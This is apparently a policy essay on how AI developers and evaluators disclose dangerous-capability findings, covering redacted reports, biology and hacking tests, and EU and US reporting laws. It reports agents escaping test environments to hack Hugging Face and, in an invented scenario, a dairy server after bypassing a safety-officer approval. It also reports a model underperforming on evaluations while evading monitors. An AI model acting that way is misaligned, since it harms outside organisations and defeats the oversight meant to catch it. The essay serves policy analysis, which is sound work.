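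In both biology and hacking, testers switched off at least some safeguards to measure what the model could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports jailbreak resistance in the same form for both fields, as the share of attacks the model refused, with a margin of error. A refusal rate is about as safe to publish in one field as in the other.

The Zero Energy range weakens the contrast over private tasks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an imitation of a company network whose design had passed a security review. Readers can learn a good deal about such a network from a report, but rerunning the test is much harder than running a public benchmark.

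### Why the reports differ

OpenAI gives danger as its reason for withholding the pandemic experts' findings. Danger explains less well why Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results. Some of them might be sensitive, but OpenAI describes the test as a way to see whether a model could help researchers choose hypotheses. A simpler reason to use unpublished results is that the model can't have read the answers.

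Hacking tests have the same problem. Suppose a public benchmark contains 100 flaws, and the model memorised working exploits for 30 of them during training. If it can solve half of the other 70 on its own, it will score 65%, although its success rate on unfamiliar flaws is 50%. OpenAI worried that exposure to old flaws had affected the model's scores, so it built an internal version of ExploitBench covering June to August 2026.

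The fields differ in how easily testers can replace questions that models have seen. People publish new software flaws all the time, so a tester can keep making fresh versions of a public benchmark. Suitable biology results take months of laboratory work, and Bio-Probe needed seven academics to provide 21 of them. A biology evaluator who publishes a question set therefore gives up questions that are hard to replace, even if they are all harmless.

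SecureBio has partly addressed the doubts of readers who can't see its questions. It made a second version of the Virology Capabilities Test that is harder to solve by shortcuts, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If the model had mainly been exploiting quirks in the original questions, its score should have dropped. This result removes one reason for doubt without revealing anything dangerous, though it doesn't prove that the answer key is right.

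Scoring is a weaker explanation. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so outsiders can rerun a hacking benchmark with little effort and get a definite result. Judging open-ended advice about a laboratory problem takes an expert. But biology tests can have definite answers too. In one of the tests for GPT-Rosalind-6, the model has to select the right options about virology problems, and EUREKA-Bench checks predictions against known results. Automatic scoring helps explain why hacking benchmarks spread so easily, but it doesn't explain why a biology question would be kept secret.

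Commercial interest probably affects which results a company emphasises. A perfect score on ExploitBench is good publicity for a model that customers might use to test their own software. But skill in biology also attracts customers, and the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum has a section on the model's benefits for medicinal chemistry and genomics. A company that only wanted to advertise would promote both skills. It would also have left out the GPT-6.2 card's disclosure that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen during development and that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals in response.

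Habit may explain the choice of comparison. Biosecurity evaluators usually ask whether a model knows more than a specialist, while hacking evaluators often ask whether it beats the previous model. Both comparisons would be useful in both fields. Defenders would learn more from the models' success if a professional team took a month to complete Zero Energy than if it took a day. Habit can't explain why the biology questions are private, however, because most biologists are used to publishing what they find.

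Danger clearly explains one of the four differences, the withheld findings, and partly explains another, the private virology questions. The other two have more to do with OpenAI's ratings and with custom. This comparison covers a handful of tests, mostly of one company's models, so another developer's reports could show a wider gap.

### A score has no patch

Nobody can patch the general ability that a score measures, so the score is useful to defenders as a warning. AISI had expected the Zero Energy test network to hold out "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). A company that had assumed the same about its own network now knows to install patches sooner and watch more closely for intruders, and it can do both without knowing the model's route through the test network.

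If a model got through such a network by using an unknown flaw in a commercial product, the product's maker would need to hear about the flaw before the public did. The success rate could still be published immediately, as long as the report didn't reveal which product had the flaw.

Delaying a score also has a different effect from delaying a vulnerability report. When Google's Project Zero waits 90 days to publish a vulnerability, the vendor can use the time to write a patch. If an evaluator waits 90 days to publish a score, nobody uses the time to remove the ability from the model, and defenders have less time to prepare. AISI published its Zero Energy results 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models in hacking by about four months, so a warning that arrives after three months leaves defenders only about one month before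 open-weight models catch up.

AISI needed time to run its tests, and defenders already knew the main point because OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating on the day of the release. AISI's result added independent evidence and showed more concretely what the rating meant.

Early warning matters even more in biology because the defences take longer to build. A company can tighten its network within weeks, but a government that wants more vaccine factories or better DNA screening may need years. A test score can support a decision to invest in these defences even if every question stays secret, provided officials trust the people who ran the test.

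Publishing a score early is also less risky because a developer can correct it later. In September 2026, OpenAI amended its GPT-6 Astra card several times, including to correct scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test. An evaluator who publishes a dangerous laboratory method by mistake cannot undo the disclosure.

### Whether the results support the conclusions

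McCaslin and colleagues complained in 2025 that many developers don't explain how their test results lead to a judgment about danger. The GPT-6.2 card still has such gaps. OpenAI admits it has not yet decided what result on the simulated laboratory test would be concerning, so readers can use the score to judge how well the model runs an experiment, but not whether it is High or Critical.

The pandemic experts' exercise has a different weakness. The experts kept their prompts simple to imitate the early stages of a search by someone without specialist knowledge. Under the 2025 framework, however, a model could be rated Critical if it helped an expert develop a new threat, and an expert would ask more detailed questions and notice which answers were worth pursuing. The verdict is therefore much more reassuring about beginners than about experts.

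Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is not confident that they don't. They scored slightly lower than the previous model on the tests for the High level and slightly higher on those for the Critical level. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reported that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Neither finding shows that the model held back on biology. But sandbagging would undermine the biology rating much more than the hacking one, because a model can hide an ability by failing on purpose but can't fake a successful network break-in.

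The hacking evaluations also don't fully test for OpenAI's Critical level. That level requires a model to find unknown flaws, but ExploitBench starts from known ones, so a perfect score is consistent with a Critical rating but can't establish it. Zero Energy is closer to the definition because the models had to find their own way through a network with no planted route. However, it is one simulated network, and the rating refers to many real systems.

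Once OpenAI has rated a model Critical, its case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against attackers that could adjust their approach after each answer, and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in a set number of attempts. This standard is demanding because a model that resists 99% of independent attacks has only about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

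OpenAI responds to doubts about its ratings mainly by saying that it doesn't rely on them alone. It says it applied its strongest safeguards so far to the GPT-6.2 models. It had also tested how well GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks without the filters that further protect the released product. The company has also been candid about the limits of some of its tests. In September it added a warning to its section on the model's own behaviour that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

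This reply works better for hacking, where OpenAI already assumes the worst about the model's ability. In biology, the company still has to show that the models are not Critical, and part of its evidence is a report the public can't read. OpenAI could let an independent biosecurity expert read that report and state publicly whether it supports the rating.

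## Tests of autonomy and of AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has let outsiders read confidential evidence about a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps build a better one, AI may improve faster than companies can make it safe or governments can respond. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

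METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, even though the subject involves neither pathogens nor software flaws.

### What METR saw and concluded

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, staffing, AI use and the processing power used to train models. METR took no payment except free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

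Some of the data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try these models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Progress on more open-ended work may differ.

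| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving, compared with the earlier period? | About 2 times as fast, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| How fast is Anthropic's combined benchmark score rising? | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| What if the analysis makes different assumptions? | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| What if it includes models from all developers? | 1.4 times |
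| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own productivity, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the results, and perhaps none of the experiments will improve the model.

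### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted evidence. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

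Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Redactions had mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated there that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it had marked.

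Readers of the November report can check METR's estimate of recent progress better than its forecast. The public version discusses the benchmark scores at length, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Governments deciding whether to act need to know whether the acceleration will continue, but on that question they have to rely most on METR's judgment. METR also cautions that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

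Even so, the public version was enough for Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, to judge that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than progress it had observed.

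### A competitor as the feared reader

When evaluators withhold details about biology or hacking, they are usually worried about criminals, terrorists or hostile states. With tests of autonomy and AI research, the worry is about other AI companies, which can legally learn from a public report and have the staff, money and computers to use what they learn. Nearly every serious rival therefore falls into what Shevlane and Dafoe called the Goldilocks zone, where readers can use a finding but haven't already made it themselves.

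This undermines the usual compromise of sharing sensitive findings within a trusted group. The Frontier Model Forum's middle tier for biology reports includes governments, trusted researchers and other developers. Anthropic could not share evidence about AI speeding up research with such a group, because it wants to keep that evidence from other developers.

There is also nothing to patch, because rivals that learn a faster way to do research can keep using it. But like other trade secrets, the evidence loses value as rivals find similar methods or the methods go out of date.

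Someone whose computer has a flaw can install an update without understanding the flaw, but people who may be at risk from faster AI development depend on governments to slow it down, demand more safety testing or prepare for its effects. Governments and voters need evidence to choose among these measures.

Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence could still be a good one. If rapid AI research is dangerous, helping other companies speed up adds to the danger. As an invented example, if the evidence let rivals work 10% faster, they would finish a year's research in about 11 months, and everyone else would have a month less to prepare. Publishing would be worthwhile if the evidence also persuaded a government to act three months sooner, but not if the government would have acted just as soon on METR's verdict alone.

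Competitors can also benefit from such reports. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before the assessment, argued that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a rival is legally and socially difficult. Published evidence would also let outside scientists form their own views and make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. These are strong reasons to publish how a company monitors its agents. They apply less well to a method for training models faster, although one document may contain both.

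### Telling a safety redaction from a commercial one

Anthropic has given both safety and commercial reasons for the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland wrote to a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers (White, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). A technique that speeds up research is a trade secret and possibly also a danger, so the label on each redaction would often have to include both reasons.

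In October, Anthropic had included information about compute and training among its examples of what was commercially sensitive, as distinct from useful to malicious actors. The data that METR reviewed included measurements of both, so by Anthropic's own categories many of the redactions were probably commercial, even if publication would also have reduced safety.

A company's treatment of readers who don't compete with it is more revealing. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, had asked for the full report. White refused to supply either the report or the missing information, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. The committee doesn't build AI models, so it could help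 a competitor only by leaking the report. Anthropic had accepted the risk of a leak when it gave METR access, though each new recipient adds to that risk. If Anthropic also refuses confidential access under strict conditions, it will be harder to believe that it is concerned only about what rivals might learn.

It is also unclear whether the withheld wording could help a rival at all. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 based on one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

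Learning how close the estimate was to two could not help a competitor speed up its research. The private report also described its central estimate as more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence may have been Anthropic's honest best guess. But that sentence left out important uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

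No black bar marked that sentence in the August report, and a report can also omit whole bodies of evidence without marking the gap. METR had no specific redactions to comment on in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. But the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by contrast, Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without redactions. An evaluator who can compare the two versions can judge whether a gap is justified as well as whether it matters.

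### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents got around restrictions on internet access and compromised the systems that run Hugging Face's service. A December Reuters story about possible EU investigations noted that Anthropic had also disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

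| Date in 2026 | What happened or became public |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| July and August | METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at OpenAI's offices |
| 26 August | METR publishes its findings |
| 31 August | METR reports a first check of its own tests for similar incidents |
| 4 September | The chair of the Commons science committee asks the UK's AI minister what companies have to report |
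| By 25 September | OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety |

The outside investigators were on site for only six days. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Despite these gaps, Cotra thinks careful readers of the report can interpret the incident about as well as METR's own staff.

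The news gave other testers a reason to search their own records. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Testers could search without knowing the details of the escape because they knew from the general warning what to look for.

In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether existing reporting requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient.

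### Three disclosure rules for one incident

An incident like this can involve a flaw in the victim's system, a failure of the test environment and troubling behaviour by the model. Each can have its own disclosure rule.

Coordinated disclosure suits flaws in the victim's system, but it needs adapting because the developer's own agent has already exploited the flaw. A security researcher who finds a flaw usually has no reason to think that anyone has done so. In this case, the developer should tell the victim as soon as it discovers the break-in, and hand over the records of what the agent did so that the victim can work out what the agent read or changed. If other organisations use the flawed software, its maker also needs a private report and time to prepare a patch.

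Failures of the test environment are harder to classify. The developer can repair its own environment without telling anyone, but other companies may have made the same mistake. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, can find such weaknesses before an agent does. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. A developer could share these details with other testers and tell the public only what type of control failed. The exact method wouldn't be safe to publish even after the developer fixed the original environment, because other environments may still be vulnerable to it. A published method could also end up in the training data of future models, as test questions do.

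The model's behaviour calls for an investigation more like one into an air accident. It should establish whether the agents knew they had left the test, and whether they cooperated or tried to hide what they were doing. The developer can retrain a model, but no patch reliably removes a tendency to break rules. A description of the behaviour would give an attacker little help, but other developers and the public could learn a great deal from it.

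Air accident investigators try to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, they send a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within a year. They also make safety recommendations to national authorities, which have 90 days to reply with what they will do or why they will do nothing. American investigators publish relevant parts of the cockpit voice recorder transcript, but the law stops them from releasing the recording. AI investigators could similarly quote the parts of a log that show why an agent broke a rule and withhold the rest, which may contain a working attack.

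Aviation accident investigators have more power than METR and Redwood Research had. They have a legal right to the wreckage and the flight recorders, and an airline cannot choose who investigates its crash. METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI for access, and the company held most of the evidence. Outside evaluators can therefore adopt accident investigators' publishing practices more easily than they can conduct the same kind of investigation.

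### From silence to a detailed report

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what the public could learn from an embedded assessment. The table matches each option with a case from 2026.

| Option | What the public learns | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Any review that nobody has disclosed |
| A statement that the review occurred | That someone looked | The US testing centre's announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations |
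| A summary report | The main conclusions and some of the reasons | OpenAI's account of what two pandemic experts found |
| A detailed report | The scope, evidence, uncertainties and recommendations | METR's report on the Hugging Face incident |

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic falls between the last two. It is long and explains its methods, but it supports several conclusions only with METR's judgment. A report's length is therefore a poor guide to how much of its reasoning outsiders can check.

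Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, much as aviation authorities have to respond to investigators.

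The November assessment met part of this standard, because METR could tell readers which redactions mattered. But Anthropic had a broad right to redact, covering any non-public information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that under a later arrangement, the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

More frequent reports would help most with risks that change quickly. But even a quarterly report may arrive too late for the owner of a system that an agent has entered, or for users of a flawed program. Those people need a direct warning, whatever the evaluator later publishes.

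### An invented case that mixes biology and hacking

Suppose a developer asks an agent to grow a rare yeast in a simulated laboratory. As in the earlier invented test, the yeast stands in for a dangerous organism. The agent writes a plan for growing it, but the laboratory's booking program, a real commercial product installed in the simulation, requires a safety officer to approve the work. The agent finds a flaw in the program and uses it to approve its own request.

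The agent grows the yeast in 14 of 20 runs. Without being told to, it also leaves the simulation in three of the 20 runs and enters the server of a real dairy, where it looks for advice about yeast.

| Part of the finding | Who hears first | What the public learns | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan for growing the organism | A biosecurity reviewer | How capable the agent was, without the method | Withholding, with a date for review |
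| The flaw in the booking program | The program's maker | The details, after a patch or a deadline | Coordinated disclosure |
| The break-in at the dairy | The dairy, at once | That it happened and what harm it did | Accident investigation |
| The gap in the test environment | The developer's security staff, then other testers | Which kind of control failed | Coordinated disclosure, without the exact method |
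| The agent's decision to break in | Independent investigators | How often it happened and what led to it | Accident investigation |
| The training that may have caused it | Independent investigators | The general cause; technical details later | A commercial redaction with an end date |
| The score of 14 out of 20 | The developer | The score and its margin of error | Prompt publication |

The dairy has to be told first. It needs to know when the agent entered, which files the agent opened and how to keep the agent out, but not the plan for growing the organism. It shouldn't have to wait until investigators understand why the agent left the simulation.

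The booking program's maker can also fix the flaw without knowing anything about the organism. If it released a patch on day 40, the tester could publish the details on day 70 under Project Zero's rule, which gives users 30 days to install it. But this flaw lets someone get around a check on dangerous biology, and laboratories may update slowly, so the tester would have good reason to warn them privately and withhold a working exploit for longer.

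When the findings are split up, the biosecurity reviewer sees an ordinary laboratory plan and the software maker sees an ordinary flaw, so neither may notice that the combination gets an organism past a safety officer. Someone who knows both fields should read the complete log before it is divided. A public warning does little harm if the combination is obvious, but warning about a less obvious one could be an attention hazard even after the maker has patched the program, because an attacker could look for similar flaws elsewhere.

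The investigators can publish the number of break-ins straight away, but they should not present three break-ins in 20 runs as a fixed 15% rate, because the true rate in similar tests could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. They should also report whether the agent was clearly told to stay inside the simulation, since breaking an explicit rule is different from misunderstanding a vague one. The full log would show both the break-ins and the instructions, but it also contains the plan for growing the organism, so it has to stay private even after every software flaw is patched.

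Suppose the investigators trace the break-ins to the agent's training, which rewarded it for completing tasks and ignored how it did so. The developer might fairly keep the technical details of its training from competitors for a while. Hiding the general cause would be much harder to justify, because those competitors may be training their own agents the same way.

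## What laws and proposals require developers to report

A developer that hides the cause of an agent's behaviour from its competitors may still have to explain it to a regulator. Since 2025 the European Union, California and New York have adopted rules on what AI developers must report. Each has one set of grounds for withholding information from the public, which covers biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

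### A full report for the EU's regulator

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models only since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

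Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with dangerous capabilities. A developer that signs the Code gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version. The Model Report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and gives all the test results needed to understand them. It also includes at least five examples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. The developer has to pick them at random, so it can't send only reassuring ones.

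Developers may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary and make cuts "to not undermine the effectiveness of safety and/or security mitigations".

Neither ground for redaction mentions public safety, so they may not cover a dangerous laboratory method. This gap probably matters little, because the summary needs only high-level descriptions, and a developer can leave such a detail out instead of redacting it. But readers may then see no sign that anything is missing.

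Scientists struggled to withhold the bird flu details in 2012 partly because no organisation was ready to receive them. The Code names a recipient in advance, the AI Office. But the office may hold dangerous transcripts from several companies, which would make it a more attractive target for spies than any single company. It also needs enough experts to read what it receives. The independent experts who led drafting of the chapter wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

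The Code also requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate access and time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, from first access to final report, took about 15. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define "appropriate" access, and they designed their three access levels partly to fill that gap. They would reserve the deepest level for cases such as a sudden jump in a model's ability.

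### California and New York

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

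| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What regulators receive | The Model Report; incident reports | Summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models; incident reports |
| What the public receives | A summary, where necessary | A safety framework; a report on each new model |
| Grounds for withholding text from the public | Keeping safeguards and security effective; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity; public safety; national security; other laws |
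| Who can see the full text | The AI Office | The law gives no agency a routine right to see it |
| How long the developer must keep it | Ten years for test records, five for incident records | Five years |
| Separate redaction rules for biology, hacking and loss of control | No | No |

Under California's SB 53, a developer that redacts a document must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or public safety. The rule doesn't help when a developer writes a vague summary instead of redacting. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were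 reasonable and made in good faith.

California has no equivalent of the AI Office's full copy. An earlier draft of the law would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final version does not require them. Officials can also learn from whistleblowers what a company has left out. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger.

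New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version let developers redact their published safety plans to protect public safety, trade secrets and privacy, among other things. State officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required, and developers had to keep the unredacted plan for as long as they offered the model and for five years afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it much closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither the original version nor California's law has a separate redaction rule for biology.

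A single list of grounds for redaction is easy to apply, and "public safety" is broad enough to cover both a pathogen and an unpatched flaw. But reasons for secrecy expire at different rates, and none of these laws requires developers to check later whether the reason for a redaction still applies. The retention periods only ensure that the unredacted text still exists if an official wants it.

### Reporting an incident

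The EU Code distinguishes between kinds of harm in its rules for reporting incidents. The reporting deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | Deadline for a first report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

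These are outer limits, since developers also promise to report without undue delay, but the order still suits hacking better than biology. If a model had helped someone start an outbreak in which cases doubled every three days, they would grow about tenfold in ten days. California's rule suits that situation better because it shortens the usual 15-day limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

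California defines an incident much more narrowly. In the invented yeast test, an agent broke into a dairy's server to look for advice. If the agent only read files, the developer would probably not have to report the breach in California, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The main exception is for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU Code would require a report within five days if the breach counted as serious.

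Neither set of rules would require the developer to tell the dairy, although other laws might require a warning. Their incident provisions require reports only to public authorities. Other developers might not hear about the incident either. Under the EU Code, a developer must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident, but it doesn't have to publish them. The Commission has issued a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

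California exempts incident reports from public records requests, which avoids the freedom-of-information problem that worried the government in the bird flu case. The state will publish anonymised totals each year from 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. These totals would show whether incidents were becoming more common, but not what type of control had failed, which another developer would need to know to check its own controls.

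### The Commission's inquiry and the exemption for research

The first test of the EU's rules concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that left their test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests, which went to leading developers around the world, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.

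On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson was more cautious, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which would be $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. SB 53, by contrast, caps its penalties at $1 million per violation.

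The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports the Commission's position, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law it is meant to explain. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Each side can cite that limit, because nobody planned for these tests to reach the real world, but the agents attacked real organisations.

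A broad exemption would leave a large gap in reporting, because regulators might not be able to ask about tests of unreleased models with their safeguards off. With a narrow exemption, a company that fears a fine for every failed test might test less or look less hard for breaches. The Code states that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to reduce that fear. A court or a clearer rule could go further by penalising companies more heavily for concealing an incident than for having one.

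### Biology reports that regulators can't compare

A regulator that receives every detail may still be unable to tell which of two models is more dangerous. In October 2026, the AI governance research organisation GovAI found that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across developers because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Suppose one company reports that beginners using its model grew yeast successfully 30% more often than beginners with a search engine, and another reports that its model beat 70% of biologists in a written test. The AI Office can't rank the two models from these results, even though neither company has hidden anything.

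GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies two other problems. Evaluations have mostly covered the ordinary public product, with less consistent attention to special access for approved users, who may get a version with fewer safeguards. Regulators also have little insight into how companies monitor and respond to biological findings before and after release. GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas:

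- testing the risks of special access for approved users;
- setting up procedures to monitor biological risks after release, escalate them and report incidents;
- reporting how well safeguards resist attempts at biological misuse;
- stating in advance what the developer will do when a model reaches each level of ability;
- reporting in a standard format how much help a model gives.

The last of these, a standard format, would do most to solve the comparison problem. It could specify the comparison group, the number of participants and the margin of error while keeping the tasks secret. But it would not be enough if every company still chose its own tasks. The AI Office could run the same private tests on every model, and it has begun to commission evaluations. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological evaluations for the office in a group that includes GovAI.

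Safeguards are at least as hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which GovAI published in June 2026, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. A company whose model refuses 99% of easy prompts may have weaker safeguards than one whose model refuses 95% of hard prompts.

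### Warning defenders about an ability

The laws in Europe and California mainly help regulators check on developers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving people who can defend against a new dual-use capability as much time as possible before the public learns of it. A dual-use capability can do serious harm but may also be useful, including for defence. The proposal is loosely based on coordinated disclosure in software security.

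The process would have four steps:

1. A developer, evaluator or independent researcher finds evidence that a model has such an ability.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, an office within the US government that Congress would choose. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator passes the important reports to groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency for its type of danger.
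4. Those agencies analyse the danger and prepare defences together with AI companies, the firms that supply computing power and others.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with two invented cases. In the first, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government works with the company to use this capability to protect critical infrastructure. In the second, improvements to a freely available biological design tool make it noticeably better at designing pathogens. The government can then track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures.

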